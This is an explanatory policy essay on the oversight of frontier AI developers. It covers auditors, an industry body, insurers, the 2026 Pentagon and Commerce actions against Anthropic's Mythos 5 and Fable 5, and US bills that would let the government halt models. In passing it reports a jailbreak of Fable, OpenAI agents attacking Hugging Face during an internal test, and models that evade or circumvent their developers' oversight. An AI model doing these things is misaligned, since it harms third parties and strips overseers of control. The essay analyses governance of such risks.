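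The insurer's position depends almost entirely on how much it covers. With a limit of $500m, as in the nuclear pool, the fault adds only 1/100 × $500m = $5m to its expected claims. It would charge the developer about $5m more, and the developer would pay that to avoid a $50m delay, unless it expected a court to make it pay for the rest of the damage. The cover would have to exceed $5bn, ten times the nuclear limit, for the extra premium alone to make waiting worthwhile. An insurer could also refuse to cover the developer at any price, but then a rival could provide the cover for the extra $5m.

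Under the other two designs, examiners earn a salary whatever they find. Like the auditors in the reformed half of the Gujarat trial, they have no client to please. But they also have little to gain from a fight with a powerful company, particularly if they might like to work there one day. Thomas expects pressure from rival developers to make up for this, since each would want the rules enforced against the others. That seems right when one developer is unusually careless, but less so when all of them have the same weakness, as OpenAI says the whole industry does, because members might then quietly agree to leave it alone.

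Speed would matter too. A supervisor of the kind Wills describes could delay the release on the day it learned of the fault. Under Thomas' plan, a developer that disputed the finding would first enter settlement talks, then could appeal to the board, the agency and finally a federal court. Those steps protect the developer if the overseer is wrong, since a three-month delay over a false alarm would cost it $50m. For a fault like this one, the best compromise might be to keep the model in restricted use during the appeal.

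### How deeply an auditor has to look

The example assumes that the auditor finds the fault, which depends on what the developer lets it see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

- Level 1 matches the best practice of January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a minimum for all frontier developers.
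- Level 2 requires more access to confidential information and less trust in the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole organisation. The paper recommends it soon for the developers closest to the frontier.
- Level 3 would take still less for granted. The paper considers it unachievable for now, for both technical and organisational reasons.
- Level 4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company, and is also out of reach today.

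Auditors get more access at higher levels. The paper lists what they might need, including the inside of a model, its training process, records of how the company uses its computers and makes decisions, and interviews with staff. In the invented case, an auditor at Level 1 might read the developer's own test results for its monitoring system, which could be wrong for the same reason the system is. At Level 2, the auditor might run new tests and ask the engineers which failures worry them. METR's current access to Anthropic probably goes beyond Level 1, while an auditor in Illinois will have to negotiate what access is "reasonably necessary" to check compliance.

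No design can yet reach Level 4, so an official, an insurer and a private auditor would all have to accept that a determined company could still deceive them. The paper suggests research to close this gap, including work on AI tools that could analyse secrets too sensitive to hand over. Until such tools exist, an auditor can make deception harder by comparing several sources, such as records, tests and interviews, because a company would have to falsify all of them consistently.

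Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its models. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Under their proposal, auditors would occasionally do a thorough review of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor for changes in between. Illinois requires one audit a year, so a developer could pass in January and replace its monitoring system in February without an auditor seeing the new one until the following year.

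The paper also proposes a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron. It would be a nonprofit with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need the government's final approval. This would fill the largest gap in the Illinois law, which makes nobody responsible for checking the quality of audits. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain a lot of work if governments adopted its proposals, and one of its contributors works for Fathom. Its proposals about demand for audits therefore deserve careful scrutiny, though its calls for disclosure of financial ties and for waiting periods between audit and industry jobs would restrict the authors' own organisations.

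### Capture, moats and civil rights

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology co-wrote a September 2026 paper that warns of regulatory capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies by making it expensive to compete with them. According to Broadband Breakfast, the paper also observes that industry's proposals mostly address catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Bogen published research on bias in Facebook's advertising before leading work on responsible AI at its parent company, Meta.

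In April, Thomas had responded to the charge that companies would capture such a body. He argued that every form of regulation can be captured, and that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, so a formal body with public procedures would at least make that influence visible. The securities industry, where FINRA operates, has had scandals too. After one in 1994, over traders' habit of avoiding certain price quotes, the Securities and Exchange Commission demanded more public representatives on governing boards. Thomas concedes that an AI body would be more exposed to capture than FINRA in one respect, because it might have only a dozen members, each with enormous political influence, but he thinks it would also be easier to watch.

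In April, Thomas proposed giving every member company a seat on the board. By July he had strengthened the design by having members elect a smaller number of industry governors, whom independent governors would outnumber by two or three. But each new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the existing independents. Thomas believes this would produce governors whom industry respects. It would also let developers veto the people who are supposed to outvote them, and they would presumably veto anyone with a reputation for being difficult. Letting the supervising agency fill some of the independent seats would reduce this risk but increase political influence.

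Thomas wants to avoid political influence because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Under his plan, only the board could remove its members. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. Both groups are hard for voters to correct because no politician can remove their members. The agency could still rewrite the body's rules and act against a developer directly, so Thomas' board is considerably more accountable than Anthropic's trust.

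Wills sees capture mainly as a problem of pay and expertise, since supervisors may defer to companies that know more than they do and offer much higher salaries. He hopes that a sense of public service and the chance to make important decisions will attract good people anyway. That will work for some, but they may still leave for industry after three years, taking valuable contacts with them. Barring them from industry jobs for a year or two after they leave would help, though it would also discourage some experts from joining.

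The argument that compliance costs protect established developers from competition depends on the size of the company. Suppose a thorough audit costs $5m. A developer with $50bn in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while one with $500m would spend 1%. Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions in computing, so compliance adds very little to the cost of entering the market. He is right about companies that train the largest models. The more serious danger is that established developers will write rules to suit their own methods, for instance by requiring a test that only works on models like theirs. Thomas would have the agency, rather than the members, set the membership threshold, which deals with part of this danger. He would also let outsiders comment on new rules before they take effect.

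None of the four designs does much about civil rights. The Illinois law sets the same threshold for catastrophic risk as California's, and covers only single incidents involving weapons, serious crimes or loss of control. If a model unfairly rejected a million job applicants, the auditor would have no duty to mention it. Thomas acknowledges that the body he proposes would leave out many of AI's risks, and Wills wants supervisors to focus on the most serious dangers so their job does not keep expanding. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader scope for auditors that includes unreliable behaviour that harms users and social effects such as addiction to AI.

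One good reason to keep an audit narrow is that a specialist in biological weapons may know nothing about fair hiring. Another is that American law already forbids employers to discriminate, with or without AI. But an employer usually cannot examine the model or the data behind it, and an auditor inside the developer can. Once a developer has arranged secure rooms, confidentiality agreements and staff interviews for one group of auditors, it could extend them to a second group with expertise in discrimination at modest extra cost.

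## Government power to stop a model: Anthropic's suspension and the bills in Congress

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but usually only a government can make an unwilling developer withdraw it. In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to drop limits on military use. Officials relied on procurement and export laws that Congress had written for other purposes. Several proposals in Congress would set rules for frontier AI, but only some would give the government power to stop a model.

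### The Pentagon ban

Anthropic signed a $200m contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides then disagreed over its terms, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk.

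The laws behind that label are meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage. No American company had publicly received it before, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth used two laws. One keeps Anthropic out of contracts for military information systems, and the other could extend the ban to civilian agencies after a government-wide review. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. Anthropic replied that the government was violating its right to free speech by punishing it for its views on AI safety, and had given it no chance to contest the label.

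Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, winning one case and losing the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March and ruled it unlawful in August. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

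The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, though other agencies can still buy it. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

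The majority's worry is reasonable for a buyer, because an army that depends on software its supplier can change has a problem whatever the supplier's motives. But the usual solution is to find another supplier, which the Pentagon could have done without calling Anthropic a threat.

The government also has a democratic argument. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that authority over the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". People who object that nobody elected Sam Altman have reason to take this seriously, because Dario Amodei wasn't elected to make military policy either. The argument is less persuasive about domestic surveillance, where the limit protects citizens from the officials who want it removed.

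### The June suspension

Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic released it only to selected organisations. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards, and Anthropic sold it to the public. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew the models from everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

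The letter did not explain the danger in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak for Fable. CNN learned that the source was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

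Anthropic said the technique was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The American government and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and nobody had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

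Commerce used export controls, which restrict the goods and technology that companies can send abroad. These rules let it impose a licence requirement immediately by writing privately to a company, as it had done fairly regularly to block sales of chip technology to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Commerce's action the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

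Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain, for two main reasons:

- The regulation that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China. The order covered foreign nationals from everywhere.
- Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

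The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers, a danger Anthropic has often warned about. Commerce could also treat particularly dangerous answers as controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks this is at least arguable, though it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters did not work. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because they had not traditionally covered it.

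Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. If he is right, Anthropic withdrew its models from hundreds of millions of people under an order that did not require it to. Complying was still sensible, because Anthropic risked penalties and was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

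A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but negotiations ended the suspension. Commerce first let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Cyber Security News (2026) adds that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

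### Safety oversight or leverage over a supplier

The Pentagon ban was mostly about who sets the limits on a product. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, and it complained that Claude might refuse an order, not that it might harm the public.

The June suspension is harder to classify. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic lost customers, which makes its warning more credible. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. So Anthropic was not the only target. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the ban after Anthropic added more safeguards, as one would expect if the concern was real.

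But the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order, and it reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Sacks' claim that Anthropic had first refused a request would explain the difference, if accurate. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The settlement also went well beyond the jailbreak by giving the government a say in how Anthropic releases future models.

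The June order was most likely both safety oversight and leverage. Officials can sincerely worry about a model and also enjoy disciplining a company that has defied them. A public explanation would have helped outsiders judge how much each motive mattered, but the letter was secret until Bloomberg obtained it.

### How a check on companies can strengthen a president

People often propose outside oversight because a few executives have too much power. But if the overseer answers to the president, some of that power may move to the White House. A president who can stop a company's best-selling product with a private letter doesn't need to make explicit threats, because the company could lose billions while it waits for a court to rule. That gives the company a reason to do what he wants, such as dropping a limit on surveillance.

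The president's officials can also decide who gets a model. For a few days in late June, only organisations the government trusted could use Mythos 5. Altman said he did not like "the government picking the customers", according to Outlook Business's *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Altman has a commercial interest in choosing his own customers, but a president who could give the best hacking tool only to his allies would be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues warned about exclusive access of this kind.

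Unlike a chief executive, a president has to win elections and leave after two terms. If the government left the companies alone, they would keep the power they have now. The better response is to split the power to stop a model among several independent people, as American government usually tries to do.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

For most of the past century, Congress could do this by creating an independent agency. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. The 1914 law that created it allowed a president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

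In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the day before Commerce lifted its controls on Fable, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the 1935 decision survives only as an exception for bodies that exercise no executive power. An agency that inspected AI developers and stopped dangerous models would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the exception would not cover it.

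Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must be accountable to him, so that he can be accountable to voters. The argument is serious because voters cannot remove a commissioner who makes bad decisions for seven years. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the decision raised the president above Congress and gave him "a power unknown even to the English Crown". The Court has so far treated the Federal Reserve separately. It let Fed governor Lisa Cook keep her job while she fights her dismissal in the lower courts, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

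A fixed term therefore no longer protects the head of a new AI agency from a president who wants a rival's model stopped or a friend's approved. The same is true of the trade commissioners now investigating AI developers. The decision matters less for the June suspension, because presidents could always dismiss a commerce secretary. Courts can still overturn an agency's decisions, and Congress can limit its powers.

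### Courts, triggers, terms and reasons

One safeguard is to make the government persuade a judge before it stops a model. In the Pentagon cases, Judge Lin blocked one designation within weeks but did not give her final ruling until August, and the other case took until late September. The June suspension, by comparison, lasted 19 days. A developer that can sue only afterwards may lose most of a model's commercial life before it wins. But a model that is already helping attackers can do a lot of damage during a hearing. Congress could allow an emergency order that expires after a few days unless a judge extends it, similar to the temporary restraining orders that federal courts already issue.

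Narrow legal grounds for a halt also prevent a president from stopping a model merely because it is politically inconvenient. Anthropic's draft bill, which it has been pitching to lawmakers, would allow a halt only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

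The word "imminent" could make this trigger too narrow. In the earlier example, society's expected loss from early release was well above the gain, but a judge could reasonably decide that an accident with a 1-in-1,000 chance is not imminent. A trigger based on expected damage would cover this case, but the judge would have to rely on numbers that nobody can measure well.

Fixed terms could still work outside the government. Thomas wants the board members of his proposed industry body, whom no president could remove, to serve staggered terms of more than four years. The body's rules would be less protected than its board, because an agency under the president could still veto them. American constitutional law does not let a private body's rules take effect without government approval. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the agency could edit the rules, require it to explain its edits,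 and let courts settle disputes.

The easiest safeguard is to require the government to publish its reasons. If Commerce had been required to explain in June why Fable was more dangerous than GPT-5.5, other developers could have checked whether the same rule applied to them. Commerce could have left out the technical details of the jailbreak. In an essay days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models and for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." After the suspension began, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power if the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

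### Five proposals and a revision

On 2 June, ten days before the suspension, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security. It told agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to the government-technology site MeriTalk, the order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. The Commerce Department then used export law to require a licence anyway, so a president's promise of voluntary oversight gives developers little protection.

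Two days after the order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have made developers with more than $500m in revenue hire licensed auditors every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would have overseen the system. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1m per violation per day, so a long violation could cost far more than under California's law.

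The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. Obernolte introduced the part on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It keeps the audits, safety frameworks and incident reports but bases coverage on research spending, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November, Politico reported that Trahan was revising the bill. Lau and colleagues summarise the changes, which include audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

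Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. Politico revealed Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its terms. MeriTalk reports that in the same month Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal science agency, would write safety standards.

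A dash in the table means that these accounts mention no provision on the point.

| Proposal | Who reviews | What triggers a halt | Who orders it | Deadlines | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order (June) | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nothing | Nobody | Up to 30 days of government access | – |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Independent auditors | – | – | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (June draft) | A uniform national standard replaces the patchwork |
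| FRONTIER Act (reported November revision) | Independent auditors, who also cover AI that builds AI | – | – | – | Displaces only weaker state laws |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | The developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations | The law itself generally blocks release | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | – |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Foreseeable, imminent risk above $1bn or 50 people | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | Overrides some, including in California |
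| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent testers; auditors | An audit must show that a model meets federal safeguards before release | – | – | – |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Only Anthropic's draft has an explicit route to a court order, but that power applies only to imminent catastrophes and may never be used, while audits would affect developers every year. Anthropic's draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the findings. The reformed Gujarat audits did much more to protect auditors' independence.

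Another clause would forbid any department except Commerce to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this clause, which would keep the Pentagon from suspending a model. But the June letter came from Commerce, so the clause would protect developers only if the law also required Commerce to go to the judge instead of sending another export-control letter.

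### One dangerous result under three bills

Suppose an outside evaluator finishes testing a model on 1 March, a month before its planned release on 1 April. The model broke into a copy of a power grid's control system in 4 out of 20 attempts, and the evaluator thinks a real attack would do $3bn of damage. The developer replies that its filters would stop customers from trying. (The case is invented.)

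Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have to tell Commerce by 4 March if it judged the risk imminent. Commerce could then ask a judge to stop the release. The potential damage is well above $1bn, so the dispute would be over whether a risk can be imminent when nobody outside the company has the model and the filters might work. A cautious judge could refuse, even though proof might come only with an attack. If the evaluator judged the risk serious but not imminent, the 72-hour reporting duty would not apply.

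The American AI Security Act would not require an imminent danger. To release the model on 1 April, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with its safety test results, by 2 March. The agency could take until 1 April to review it, or until 1 May with an extension, and the developer would generally have to make the changes it recommended. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model even if it could be used to attack the grid. That rule sensibly stops a president from blocking a model by delaying the review, but it also makes safety depend on the agency having enough staff.

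Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is a good reason to involve the NSA in judging whether a model could help attack the grid. However, the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which has spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic. The NSA also hacks foreign computers, and the review would give it early knowledge of how well every new model can do so.

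The FRONTIER Act would produce the most paperwork and the least delay. The developer would presumably include the successful attack on a copy of a grid in its risk assessment, and an auditor could check whether the company had followed its own framework. If the company had committed in that framework to holding back such a model, it could face penalties for releasing it. Without that commitment, it could release the model on time. The incident deadlines might not apply either, because the attack was a test and hurt no one.

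A model that its developer never planned to sell can cause harm before the government reviews it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before the NSA's review would normally begin. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could suspend use of a model that evades its developer's controls, but an evaluator would have to notice the danger in time, and the break-in at Hugging Face lasted only three days. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have taken internal risks seriously, since Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the June draft required frameworks to cover models that circumvent oversight inside the company. Such a requirement might have led OpenAI to secure its tests better, which would have been more useful than halting the model after the attack.

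### Should federal law displace state law?

Preemption means a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would be able to enforce the new federal standards.

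Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would help China catch up, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Only three states have such laws, and those laws are similar, but her argument has some force because a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily follow contradictory rules about how to train it. The federal government also has classified information on weapons and hacking that states lack.

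Opponents say the states have acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft turned the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. States could not respond with new rules for three years. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example of normal progress, AI would advance by a factor of 729 (9 × 9 × 9) in that time. The federal audits would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so the states could regain their power just as the national rules ended.

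Preemption would also concentrate power. If the president controls the federal overseer and states cannot make their own rules, an administration that likes a developer can protect it by doing nothing. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standard would reduce this danger, but they could not strengthen a standard that proved too weak. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows the value of a second government willing to act.

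Earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then tried to get a similar result by ordering the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states with AI laws the department considered onerous.

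Trahan's reported revision is a compromise that would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. This seems the best of the options, because developers would get a national minimum and states could still go further. But deciding which law is stricter could take a lot of legal work. The June draft, for example, required audits twice as often as Illinois does but gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York. A court would have to compare such laws one provision at a time.

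### The bills after the midterms

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. As a result of the midterms, Democrats will then control both houses, but they will still need Republican votes to pass them.

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package. By 1 December he had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. She probably could in a Democratic House, but she would lose the Republican best placed to win over others in his party. The states' power to go further than federal law is likely to be one of the hardest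 points to settle.

The American AI Security Act has sponsors from both parties and has gone to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence. Anthropic's draft still needs a member of Congress to introduce it. Cantwell's framework is not yet a bill either. She chaired the Senate Commerce Committee until 2025 and could chair it again in January, which would let her schedule hearings on her plan. Until Congress passes a bill, the voluntary order of 2 June and the export law that the Commerce Department used ten days later remain in place.
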